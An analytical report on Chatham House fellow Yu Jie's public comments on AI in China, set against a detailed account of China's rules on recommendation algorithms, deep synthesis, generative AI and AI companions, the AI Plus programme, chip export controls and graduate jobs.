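# Yu Jie on China's regulation of AI

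## Yu Jie and her public statements on AI in China

Yu Jie is a Senior Research Fellow on China at Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs. She studies the link between China's domestic political economy (who holds power, where the money goes, how households fare) and its behavior abroad. She approaches artificial intelligence from that perspective.

Since 2022 the Chinese government has introduced three sets of AI rules. One covers recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos, goods or jobs a user sees. Another covers deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. The most recent covers generative AI services, such as chatbots, that companies offer to the public. Over the same period Beijing has pressed companies and public bodies to adopt AI quickly. Yu has said a good deal about that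 push and the reasons for it, but her only known comment on the rules is one sentence in a 2023 paper.

From 2009 to 2011 she was a management consultant in Roland Berger's London office, where she worked on Chinese state-owned companies investing in Europe and European multinationals trying to enter the Chinese market. She then headed China Foresight, a project at LSE IDEAS, the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, for seven years, until 2018. *Dr Yu Jie*, her official Chatham House biography, gives these dates. Much of the project's work was briefing officials. LSE IDEAS's *Impact* lists audiences ranging from staff at 10 Downing Street to the EU's diplomatic service, and records a talk Yu gave at an informal G7 meeting in Rome in 2017.

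She still works for both business and government. According to Chatham House, she advises FTSE 100 companies and large financial institutions on China's economy and politics, briefs officials from G20 governments, and leads a research project on China studies with EU and UK public funding. Global Outlook's *Yu Jie* lists testimony to the Foreign Affairs and International Trade committees of the House of Commons. An older profile, LSE's *Dr Yu Jie*, also lists briefings for the Silk Road Fund, a Chinese state investment fund in Beijing, and describes her expertise as Chinese foreign policy and China's relations with the EU and the UK. None of these biographies mentions technology law. She analyses party documents, senior appointments and budgets for diplomats and investors, and her remarks on AI mostly concern money, jobs and political incentives.

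Yu Jie shares her name with a Chinese essayist and critic of the Communist Party who went into exile in the United States in 2012.

### The party, the ministries and the law

China has two parallel hierarchies, the government and the Communist Party. The government consists of the State Council, which is the cabinet, and the ministries under it. The party has a Politburo of 24 members and, above it, a Standing Committee of seven that makes the most important decisions. Each province also has both a governor and a party secretary, and the secretary ranks higher. The party steers the ministries by choosing the people who run them, keeping party committees inside them, and setting up commissions of senior leaders who decide policy for a whole field.

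*China's new scientists* (Yu, 2023) is about five scientists who joined the Politburo in October 2022, which Yu takes as a sign that the leadership cared less about double-digit growth than before and more about withstanding shocks from abroad. The paper also describes the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the National People's Congress, China's legislature, endorsed in March 2023. The commission sits directly under the Politburo and has authority over the Ministry of Science and Technology. Yu writes that under Xi Jinping the line between what government departments run and what the party oversees has blurred, and that politics intrudes on research far more than it did in the 1990s and early 2000s.

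The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, is the most important body for AI and leads on the AI rules. Yu observes that it increasingly enforces data rules itself and does much more than advise the State Council. Since 2018 at the latest, the CAC and the office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission have been one organisation with two names, one for party business and one for government business. The CAC's tie to the party is therefore older than March 2023, when Yu says direct party control began. Her larger point still holds that a company dealing with the CAC is dealing with the party as well as with a regulator.

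In the same month, the government created a National Data Bureau inside the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. The bureau's job is to regulate and develop the digital economy, including its cloud infrastructure. Yu sees the two changes together as evidence that Beijing wants to expand the digital economy and fix digital weaknesses that might threaten national security.

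Most of what the CAC issues on AI is not "law" in the strict Chinese sense. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, and the State Council issues administrative regulations, which rank below them. Ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue departmental rules, which rank lower still and usually have "measures" or "provisions" in the title. Under China's Legislation Law, a departmental rule may not contradict anything above it. It also may not reduce citizens' rights or add to their duties unless a law or a State Council decision provides a basis. Agencies can create only light penalties on their own, so heavier ones have to come from statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law.

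In exchange, an agency gains speed, because it can draft a measure, collect comments and issue the final text within months, with no vote in the legislature. The CAC published its draft on generative AI in April 2023 and the final version in July. The final version is titled Interim Measures, so companies can expect it to be revised.

Yu explains that in digital policy the central government gives general guidance, provinces and cities adapt it, and a local pilot often comes before a national roll-out. Two of the five scientists she discusses made their names partly in this way. Yuan Jiajun, as party secretary of Zhejiang, looked for market-based ways to give businesses access to data and had the province build a public cloud system. Ma Xingrui promoted digital currency in Shenzhen and wanted Guangdong to be among the first to try any digital scheme the central government devised. Yu leaves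 open whether either man's approach would work in poorer regions.

Unlike these rules, a Five-Year Plan sets out the state's economic and social priorities, which ministries, provinces, banks and companies have to act on. The 15th plan covers 2026 to 2030. The leadership published a framework of some 16,000 words, in 15 chapters and 61 sections, in late October 2025, and the National People's Congress adopted the plan the following March. In *China's Five-Year Plan bets on a risky new direction*, Yu (2025) responds to doubts that a blueprint for so large a country can be of much use over five years. She calls the plans the bedrock of national policy since 1949 because they set out how the leadership intends to steer the economy and project power abroad.

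The plans cover regulation as well as subsidies. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, makes this point in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 15th plan. She cites Chapter 5, on emerging and future industries, which gives regulation a prominent place. These industries include biopharmaceuticals, quantum technology and embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines.

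### What she has said

Two recent statements on AI are clearly Yu Jie's own. The first is her signed article on the Five-Year Plan in *The World Today*, Chatham House's magazine. The second is a set of spoken answers from April 2026, when she discussed the Chinese economy in London with two colleagues, James Kynge and David Lubin; Chatham House has published the transcript. The 2023 paper on the scientists is older. An opinion article, *China’s quest for self-reliance risks choking innovation* (Yu, 2023), repeats the paper's argument in short form and survives as a repost on a blog. The earliest item is a Chatham House webinar from early in Joe Biden's presidency, *US-China Tech Decoupling and the Global Implications*.

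| Date | Kind of statement | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Early Biden presidency | Spoken, webinar (Chatham House) | Technological self-reliance, the 14th Five-Year Plan, international standards |
| 24 July 2023 | Signed research paper (Yu) | Scientists in the Politburo; digital governance; one sentence on generative AI rules |
| September 2023 | Opinion article, known from a repost (Yu) | Self-reliance and freedom in research; nothing on AI rules |
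| 15 December 2025, updated 11 March 2026 | Signed magazine article (Yu) | The 15th Five-Year Plan, including AI Plus and jobs |
| April 2026 | Spoken answers, London (Chatham House) | Public attitudes to AI, official messaging, jobs, education, company influence, chip controls |

The sentence on generative AI closes a passage about the digital economy. Yu writes that China has not yet found a workable balance between the economic benefits of digital technology and control over it. Because Xi puts so much weight on ideology, she thinks commercial opportunity and national security will inevitably conflict. She cites as an example, without elaborating, the regulation of "ChatGPT and other generative AI", which she says is meant to make such products embody "socialist values".

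Her footnote cites a *Financial Times* report of 11 April 2023, the day the CAC released its draft. Her paper came out on 24 July, after the CAC had published the final Interim Measures, which differed from the draft in important ways, but she does not discuss them. The remark is therefore good evidence that she saw ideological control as a purpose of the draft rules. It is not evidence of what she thinks of the final text, still less of her view of the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, which were already in force but which the paper does not mention.

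In the pages around that sentence, Yu gives her general view of digital governance. She holds that technology carries values and cannot exist in a political vacuum. She attributes the differences between Beijing's approach and Western norms to political ideology, the roles of central and provincial governments, and geopolitics. Her explanation covers the system as a whole, and she does not apply it to any specific duty of AI service providers.

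Her explanation of why Beijing cares so much about technology predates the chatbot boom. In the webinar she counted 47 uses of the word "innovation" in the 14th Five-Year Plan. She said the plan never named the United States, but she read it as a guide to surviving American pressure. She also pointed out that the plan had widened national security to include financial resilience and technological self-reliance, on top of food, water and medical supplies. Four years later she made much the same argument about the 15th plan, in which economic security now ranked equally with prosperity as a goal. Her account of AI policy is therefore consistent with a reading of Chinese politics that she already held, and she did not arrive at it by studying the AI rules.

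Yu also discussed international rule-making in the webinar. She spoke of "discursive power", by which she meant the ability to shape an international debate, and the resulting standards, from the very beginning. She did not expect China to force its technical standards on multinational companies. If enough firms use a standard to sell in the Chinese market, she argued, it becomes the international standard in practice, and she compared this to what Microsoft had done in the past. She was talking about telecoms, with early work on 6G networks at the International Telecommunication Union as her example, and did not apply the argument to AI.

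The April 2026 answers are imperfect evidence. They were unscripted, and the transcript is rough. Where Yu used the idiom "eating bitterness", meaning enduring hardship, the transcriber heard "ETO businesses". Her general points are clear, but the transcript is a weak basis for conclusions that depend on a single word. Some of the answers are also short additions to a colleague's point. When Kynge called American export controls on AI chips a complete failure, she added that they had accelerated China's own semiconductor industry, and she gave some of the credit to roads, water supply and cheap electricity. She said more about how the state funds innovation, and mentioned a research paper of her own that was soon to appear.

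That evening, the chair asked Kynge, not Yu, whether the party worries about losing control to technology companies and autonomous systems. Kynge replied that officials were already uneasy about OpenClaw, a foreign AI agent popular in China, because of its weak security. He recalled that regulators had cancelled the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last moment in 2020, and wondered whether AI might provoke a similar reaction, though he said he had no evidence that it would. Yu said only a few words in this exchange, about the year and what Ant Group was.

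Yu's 2023 paper, 2025 article and April 2026 answers do not analyse the 2020–21 measures against technology companies, of which the Ant decision was the first major shock. The closest she comes is in the 2023 paper, where she says, without naming a case, that small and medium-sized technology firms are concerned about inconsistent policy and interference from ideologically minded party officials.

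Chatham House's other publications cannot fill the gap, because the institute states that it holds no opinions of its own and that its authors are responsible for theirs. Kynge wrote the article closest to the subject of AI rules, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Yu's authorship is unconfirmed for two other Chatham House comments, *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), on China's invitation to the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, and *China’s Five Year Plan commits to economic resilience* (2026). The second is close in theme to her December article, but that does not establish that she wrote it.

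Yu writes columns for Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers. Its page *Yu Jie* lists four pieces from September 2022 to September 2024, one of them co-written. Judging by their titles, they cover American elections, Russia, climate and the balance of world power, and none is about AI. Yu also comments for the BBC, the *Financial Times* and *Foreign Policy*, and she has given evidence to Parliament, so the five items in the table are not her full public record.

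## China's rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI

China's AI rules began with news apps, though Yu's one sentence on the rules was about chatbots. In 2017 the party turned against ByteDance, whose app Toutiao used an algorithm to choose each reader's stories. The party wanted to control that choice. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he found that the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" first appeared in Chinese state media during the dispute with ByteDance.

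### Recommendation algorithms

The first rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, took effect on 1 March 2022. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) is an English translation of the full text. The rules bind anyone who uses these algorithms to provide online information services in mainland China. Article 2 defines the algorithms broadly to include personalised feeds, search filters, rankings and software that dispatches work, so the rules apply to food delivery apps as well as news apps.

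The content rules require providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" (Article 6) and to display material that fits them on front pages, in hot-search lists and in pop-up windows (Article 11). Providers need a licence to carry news and may not generate fake news (Article 13).

Article 17 gives users the right to switch off personalised recommendations, delete the tags a platform has attached to them, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. Articles 18 and 19 protect minors and older people. Article 20 requires platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest, and Article 21 bans unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits.

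The clause on workers had little to do with the party's original worry. In 2020 a magazine article, drawing on research by Chinese sociologists, described how delivery apps' algorithms exploited riders and put them in danger. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year the CAC had written protection for such workers into the rules. Sheehan (2024) uses this episode in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* to argue that journalists, academics and companies shape Chinese AI rules alongside officials.

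The rules also created the algorithm registry. Services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that could sway opinion or move people to act together, must file details of their algorithms and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting (Article 24). If the documents are complete, the CAC or its local office has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display (Articles 25 and 26). These services also need a security assessment (Article 27). Sheehan reports that some companies have had to make more than five filings for a single app because each algorithm needs its own.

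The CAC coordinates enforcement and shares it with the telecoms, public security and market regulation authorities (Article 3). The rules create their own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), which are trivial for a large platform. These fines do not apply to breaches of the main content duties or of the clauses on minors, workers and prices. Article 32 leaves those breaches to be punished under other laws and rules.

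### Deep synthesis

The second set of rules, on deepfakes, took effect on 10 January 2023. Face-swap videos had drawn public attention and made regulators worry about deepfakes. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, promoted "deep synthesis" as a less alarming name, and regulators adopted it. This was an early case of the corporate influence that Yu described in 2026.

AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), from an online collection of AI laws, contains the full text in English. The rules bind companies that offer such services, the firms that supply the technology, app stores and, for some duties, users. Providers must:

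- verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity card number (Article 9);
- review what users enter and what the system produces (Article 10);
- prompt anyone editing another person's face or voice to notify that person and obtain consent (Article 14);
- put a technical mark in generated content, and a visible label on content that might mislead the public (Articles 16 and 17).

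Nobody may remove the labels (Article 18). Article 4 requires services to follow the "correct political direction", and Article 6 bans fake news. Services that could influence public opinion must also file in the registry (Article 19) and carry out a security assessment before adding new functions that could also do so (Article 20).

The CAC again leads, with the telecoms and public security authorities. They can require a provider to stop registering users or suspend a service when they find a serious security risk (Article 21), but the rules set no fines of their own.

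### A chatbot's path through the system

The agencies signed the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules already covered question-and-answer software, but CAC officials thought them inadequate. Labels do little to control what a general-purpose chatbot writes, and the rules applied only to internet services. The Interim Measures, signed by the CAC and six other agencies, followed on 15 August 2023. The text is in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

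The measures do not apply while a Shanghai company tests its chatbot internally, because Article 2 exempts research and development that does not serve the public. They apply once the company opens the chatbot to the public, whether through its own app or through a programming interface that lets other firms build on it (Article 22).

By then the company must meet the measures' requirements for training data. Article 7 requires lawful sources, respect for intellectual property, and consent or another legal basis for personal information. Article 8 requires clear instructions and training for the people who label data. The measures did not explain how to check compliance with these requirements. Several months later TC260, the technical standards committee that works with the CAC, published detailed tests for illegal content in training data and in a model's answers (Singer and Sheehan, 2026,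 *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*).

If the chatbot could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm in the registry (Article 17 of the Interim Measures). In practice, companies have waited for the CAC's approval before opening chatbots to the public. Customers then sign a service agreement (Article 9 of the Interim Measures), and the company checks their identities (Article 9 of the deep synthesis rules).

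A company that offers a chatbot is legally responsible for its answers as the "producer" of the content. Article 4 bans incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information, and requires the service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". If the chatbot produces something illegal, Article 14 requires the company to stop and remove it, retrain the model or take similar corrective steps, and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law, the company must restrict or cut off the service, keep the records and report the violation.

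The company labels the chatbot's output under the deep synthesis rules. It must run a complaints channel with published deadlines (Article 15), and users can also complain directly to regulators (Article 18). Inspectors may ask about its training data and algorithms, and the company must help them (Article 19).

### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC's April draft, available as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), would have been much harder to obey than the final text. A language model writes by predicting likely text, so no company could promise that every answer would be true. Companies also could not guarantee the accuracy of training data copied from millions of websites. The final text replaced several such guarantees with a duty to make an effort.

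| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products serving the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public; express exemption for research and internal use (Art. 2) |
| Accuracy of answers | Content must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Effective measures to improve them (Art. 7) |
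| Security assessment | Before any product serves the public (Art. 6) | For services that could influence public opinion (Art. 17) |
| Real names | Required (Art. 9) | No clause, though the deep synthesis duty remains |
| Profiling of users | Banned unless other laws allow it (Art. 11) | No ban; new ban on collecting unnecessary personal information (Art. 11) |
| Overreliance and addiction | Prevention for all users (Art. 10) | Prevention for minors (Art. 10) |
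| Banned output | Retraining or similar steps within three months (Art. 15) | Correction and a report to regulators, with no fixed deadline (Art. 14) |
| Fines set by the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) |

The CAC also expanded the draft's support for the technology, which was limited to one article. In the final text, the agency promises "tolerant and cautious" supervision (Article 3), supports new uses in every industry (Article 5) and calls for domestic innovation in chips and algorithms, shared computing power and more public training data (Article 6).

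The final text kept the draft's clause on political content almost unchanged, so Yu's remark about "socialist values", which referred to the draft, also applies to Article 4 of the final text. The CAC dropped demands that would have stopped companies from launching products at all, but kept control over the political content those products may generate.

### Labels and AI companions

In March 2025 the CAC and other agencies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content. Article 2 ties them to all three earlier sets of rules, according to a translation by the law firm Sidley, *Methods for identifying synthetic content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). The measures took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a national standard giving the technical details, so companies had the instructions from the first day, whereas in 2023 they had to wait months for TC260's tests.

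The newest rules deal with AI companions. The CAC and four other agencies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are covered only if they do this too. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the earlier rules still apply. A company that adds a virtual girlfriend mode to its ordinary chatbot would have to comply with both the earlier rules and the new ones.

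Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Adults get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use (Article 18), and providers may not keep them talking when they ask to leave (Article 19). If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, providers must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13). Providers must assess safety at launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Article 22). Fines can reach 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health (Article 30).

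The CAC again softened some of the demands that would have burdened companies most. Its December 2025 draft required separate consent before a provider could train a model on any user's conversations. Singer and Sheehan thought this would affect companies severely, since nearly all of them use such data, and saw the clause as one of the most likely to be weakened or dropped. The final text requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information (Article 16). It also drops the draft's requirement that a human take over a conversation about self-harm. However, the CAC tightened the rules on minors. The draft would have let them use emotional companions with a guardian's permission, whereas the final text bans virtual partners and relatives for them outright.

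*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba began withdrawing user-created agents from Doubao and Qwen before the rules took effect. Tencent also announced a suspension of Yuanbao's agent features.

Regulating companions is one part of a wider push on human-like AI. In the same spring, ten government departments introduced ethics reviews for AI work, and the CAC asked for comments on draft rules for digital humans, which are computer-generated characters. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by 段, 王 and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, links these measures to a common concern that people are easier to influence when software behaves like a person.

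### Control, industry and protection

The clauses serve at least three purposes, and the table sorts the main clauses by their likely purpose. The sorting is approximate because a deepfake label can protect the victim and also help the state suppress political rumours. The entries for human-like AI draw partly on City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the complete text.

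| Motive | Recommendation algorithms | Deep synthesis | Interim Measures | Human-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political control | Approved values, licensed news, no manipulation of opinion (6, 11, 13, 14) | Political direction, fake news, real names, content review (4, 6, 9, 10) | Banned content, reports to regulators (4, 14) | Banned content, values in training data (8, 11) |
| Industrial policy | No support clause | No support clause | Research exemption, light supervision, chips and data (2, 3, 5, 6) | Exclusions, support for chips and new uses, test platforms (2, 3, 6, 28) |
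| Social stability | Switch-off, minors, older people, workers, prices (17–21) | Consent for faces and voices, labels (14, 17) | Discrimination, minors, privacy, complaints (4, 10, 11, 15) | Dependence, self-harm, minors, older people, personal data (8, 13–19) |

The rules did not include support for industry until 2023, when China had a chatbot industry to protect and was trying to catch up with the United States. By then the CAC shared responsibility with the economic planning agency and the science ministry, neither of which had signed the first two sets of rules.

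Sheehan calls information control the first and overriding goal of the AI rules. He also thinks Chinese policymakers are grappling in earnest with what AI does to people, and that they want China to lead the world in the technology, with leadership in regulating it only a bonus. The clauses fit this account fairly well. Every set of rules includes political content duties and protections for the public, while support for industry came later. Sheehan found little sign that Xi Jinping personally directs the details. In his account, Xi sets broad priorities, and officials, scholars and companies argue over the rest. Yu's explanation from ideology and security helps explain the first row of the table, but it would not have predicted the clause on delivery riders.

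The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang is more sceptical. She argues that the rules do little to protect the public and mainly help the industry, partly by signalling that the state wants AI companies to grow. Her best evidence is the Interim Measures. The final version of July 2023 dropped the April draft's ban on profiling, its deadline for correcting bad output and its general duty to prevent addiction, and added a research exemption and promises of support for companies.

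Her argument fits the earlier and later rules less well. The 2022 rules gave users and delivery workers specific claims against platforms, although weak penalties may have limited the value of these claims. The 2026 rules on AI companions restored fines and protection for adults against dependence, and led large companies to withdraw products. Singer and Sheehan believe Chinese AI companies still bear perhaps the heaviest compliance burden in the world, even though regulators have spent three years streamlining the process.

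### Yu on convenience and privacy

In April 2026 the chair of the London discussion asked Yu whether Chinese consumers and businesses are more open to AI tools than people in Britain, who might worry about privacy or security. Yu thought acceptance of new technology was perhaps much higher in China. She attributed this to the prestige of science since the 1950s, when physics and chemistry were the subjects that led to jobs. Her mother, a 70-year-old pensioner, had tried to explain to her how the AI agent OpenClaw works.

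She also credited the government's messaging. According to the Chatham House transcript, she said that official propaganda and social media present AI as making life more convenient and business more efficient. She said that intrusion on privacy and the amount of data the government can collect about an individual are "less discussed". She did not mention any of the AI rules in this answer.

The rules do contain privacy duties. Under Article 11 of the Interim Measures, a chatbot company may not collect unnecessary personal information or illegally share what users type, and it must handle requests to see, correct or delete personal data. Companion services must let users copy and delete their chat histories. These duties are consistent with Yu's point, which was about public discussion, because a subject can be regulated in detail even when few people debate it.

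Her remark also combined companies' use of personal data with the state's collection of it. The rules restrict what companies may do with the data, but they don't limit how much the state may collect. Several clauses make state access easier by requiring companies to verify identities, keep logs, report illegal activity and hand over data during inspections. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires officials to keep any personal information they see confidential, but this applies only once they have the data.

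The Chinese public does discuss some harms from AI, and the outcry over delivery riders changed the law. CSIS's *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河* translates a Chinese commentary on the right to switch off recommendations, which took effect in March 2022. The commentary welcomed the right as a world first and then discussed the difficulties of putting it into practice. Three months after Yu spoke, Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) described the dangers of emotional dependence and cited a survey of more than 8,500 minors, over a fifth of whom said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. Xinhua is the state news agency, so official messaging is less uniformly positive than Yu's short answer suggests. But these examples all concern what companies and their products do to people, not data collection by the state, where her observation is strongest.

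Her evidence for social acceptance is weaker. She offered a family anecdote and a historical explanation. James Kynge, on the same panel, had just spent two weeks in China and was amazed at how many people were concerned about the rise of AI. Both impressions may be right, since someone can enjoy using an AI agent and still fear losing a job to one.

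## The AI Plus programme, industrial policy and jobs

Yu, too, sees jobs as the weak point of China's push for AI. In her December 2025 article on the 15th Five-Year Plan, she explains why Beijing wants AI so much, then asks whether the country can pay for it without leaving households and unemployed young people behind.

### Security and growth in the 15th plan

China's plans put nominal growth first from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping began to open the economy. The 15th plan puts equal emphasis on economic security, which Yu attributes to Beijing's worry about depending on foreign suppliers of semiconductors, aircraft engines and other advanced technology. The plan's framework calls for supply chains that can survive "even dangerous storms", a phrase she connects with Donald Trump's tariff war.

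Beijing expects technology to provide both security and growth. In the 14th plan it sought breakthroughs in AI, robotics and quantum computing, and in the 15th it expects companies to turn them into large-scale production. The framework also proposes a "new national system", which Yu explains as even stronger central control over where money and other resources go, with priority for strategic sectors.

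Her main doubt is about limited resources. China's GDP per head is $13,800, and she thinks the country needs growth of around 5 per cent a year to reach the level of a mid-tier developed country. In March 2026 the government set a target of 4.5 to 5 per cent, the lowest since published records began in the 1990s, according to a Chatham House comment.

Yu describes the plan as a "clear break" with every plan since 1978, which is too strong if she means the 15th plan alone. The Strategist's *China's five-year plan confronts economic reform amid geopolitical competition* (2025) found that the party's recommendations kept the overall goals and priorities of earlier plans. The Tony Blair Institute's *Preparing for "Changes Unseen in a Century"* (2026) expected the plan to go further in the direction of the 14th. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, dates the central role of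 technological self-reliance to late 2020, and Yu's own webinar remarks on the 14th plan fit that date. Elsewhere in the article she calls the new plan the "final consolidation" of a shift towards technology, which is closer to the evidence. The shift began before ChatGPT and Washington's broad chip controls of October 2022, so neither can have started it, though both may have strengthened it.

### AI Plus

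AI Plus began in 2024 as little more than a slogan, which Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, called a "policy meme". It gave ministries no specific tasks, but it showed everyone in the system what the leadership wanted and made it easier to raise money for AI projects. Liaoning, a province with a heavy-industry base, responded by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. Doctors were already using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to help plan treatment, and officials were using them to search for missing people.

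In August 2025, a month after Singer and Sheehan's paper, the State Council set targets for the penetration rate of AI devices, agents and applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss*. Kynge told the April 2026 audience in London that the 90 per cent target applies to six sectors. The penetration rate measures how widely people and companies use the tools, and it is much easier to raise than productivity. A factory with one AI scheduling program and a factory run almost entirely by robots might both count as users.

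Kynge thought China had already reached its 2030 goal in many areas. According to the Chatham House transcript, he said that 67 per cent of industrial enterprises were using AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. He also said that the number of tokens, or small units of text, that Chinese models process had risen by 40 per cent between December and March. He gave no source for either figure.

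Yu counted the chapters of the final plan before the event and said that four of the 18 concerned algorithms, the digital economy and AI. In her December article, she discusses AI Plus mainly as a possible source of work for AI engineers, data specialists and content creators. She also mentions the framework's suggestion of using AI to care for the elderly, which she says addresses only one symptom of an ageing population.

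### Companies, provinces and the centre

A doctoral student at the London event asked about the long-term effects of Chinese AI companies depending more on state money than Western ones do. Yu rejected the "conventional wisdom" that the central government leads everything. She said many of these fields are extremely new to officials, so the process starts with leading companies asking for funds. Officials then allocate the money to familiar names. A company that grows big enough is eventually invited to help make policy.

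Yu called companies "a de facto decision-maker" and gave the example of a robotics company in Hangzhou that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had visited. She did not name it, but said its chair now sits on a board that helps make policy on humanoid robots. She ended more cautiously, describing an interaction between companies and the state.

Another member of the audience asked how China's economic structure would help it deploy AI at scale. Kynge said that businesses were adopting AI because they feared losing to competitors. Yu added that every major Chinese policy initiative is first of all a political campaign. The party holds its next congress in October 2027, and provincial party secretaries and governors who want a seat on the Politburo need a record of growth and high-tech investment. Backing AI is therefore part of their political mission.

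The two claims fit together reasonably well, since one is about who shapes support for innovation and the other is about why local leaders are so eager to join in. An ambitious governor needs impressive projects before October 2027, and companies have projects to offer, so they can have real influence even though Beijing chose the priority. *Weekly China Insight* (2026), from the consultancy Kreab, describes a similar arrangement for the Five-Year Plan, in which the economic planning agency did most of the drafting and consulted state-owned and private enterprises, among others.

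Her April answer is harder to reconcile with her December article, where the "new national system" means tighter central control over resources. Perhaps Beijing picks the sectors and companies influence who gets the money within them, but Yu does not say so. The Hangzhou example does not settle this, because the 14th plan had already made robotics a priority. A case in which companies persuaded Beijing to adopt or drop a priority would be stronger evidence. The softening of the 2023 draft on generative AI, for which Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied, shows that companies can influence regulation, but it is weak evidence that they influence funding.

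Success can also bring a company under closer control. Singer and Sheehan write that after DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly surrendered their passports. These measures reduced DeepSeek's freedom to run its business, even though it had become more important to the state.

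The campaign also has drawbacks. Yu notes that the framework tells provinces not to duplicate one another's industries, but the incentive she describes gives every ambitious leader a reason to build an AI industry. *(Re)Centralization* (2024), a study of Chinese science policy, found that local engagement often deviated from national needs. Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the country's innovation drive "spray and pray" because the state funds many ventures, many of which fail, and a few real champions justify the effort. In the Asia Global Institute's *China's Innovation Drive* (2026), she describes a familiar cycle in which the state mobilises behind a national priority and tolerates significant gaming of targets.

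Singer and Sheehan saw signs of this in 2025. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in the first quarter from a year earlier, while state-owned enterprises and indebted local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. The same groups did much the same after Beijing published its first national AI plan in 2017. Some of this demand may fade after the party makes its 2027 appointments if Yu is right about promotions, but most of it will last if Kynge is right about competition.

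Yu promised a paper on innovation funding in April, but it is not among her known publications. Chatham House's *'China shock 2.0' and Europe's industrial future* (2026) is instead about how the EU and UK can keep their industries competitive, and it is unconfirmed whether she wrote it. For now, her account of company influence rests on one example and a short spoken explanation.

### Chips and export controls

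Kynge argued that US export controls had failed. He said traders in a Tianjin market openly sold banned Nvidia chips, Chinese companies used data centres abroad, and Huawei had linked 15,000 of its own chips into a cluster that could outperform a similar Nvidia system. Yu then said the controls had accelerated China's semiconductor industry.

Her claim goes further than his, and some of his evidence weakens it. If Chinese companies can easily buy banned Nvidia chips in Tianjin, they have less reason to switch to Huawei. Other factors also contributed. Alibaba and Baidu had developed AI chips before the 2022 controls, and USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, reports pressure from the Chinese leadership to use domestic hardware. Yu also credited infrastructure and cheap power, which do not depend on US policy.

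The controls have probably done some damage too. In mid-2025 Singer and Sheehan thought a lack of advanced chips might be delaying DeepSeek's next model. Kynge told the same London audience that computing power was running short and that one Chinese company had raised its price per token by 50 per cent.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the world's strongest models at the time. Analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) thought it showed the limits of the controls. The model is good evidence that the controls did not keep Chinese labs away from the frontier. Testing Yu's claim that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking would require a separate estimate of how fast the industry would have grown without them.

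### Graduates, factories and parents

In April Yu described a mismatch between the jobs young people want and the jobs that exist. Many want office work, which was plentiful when property and internet companies were booming but is now disappearing. Factories, especially in southern China, lack highly skilled workers, and she said the vacancies require training in large language models. She took the plan's chapter on education as a sign that policymakers already expect AI to cause "massive job losses" and want schools and universities to prepare students for different work.

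China Daily, a state newspaper, similarly argues that too many students graduate in fields such as law, foreign languages and finance, while employers need practical and technical skills. This explanation suits the government because it blames degree courses rather than an economy that creates too few jobs.

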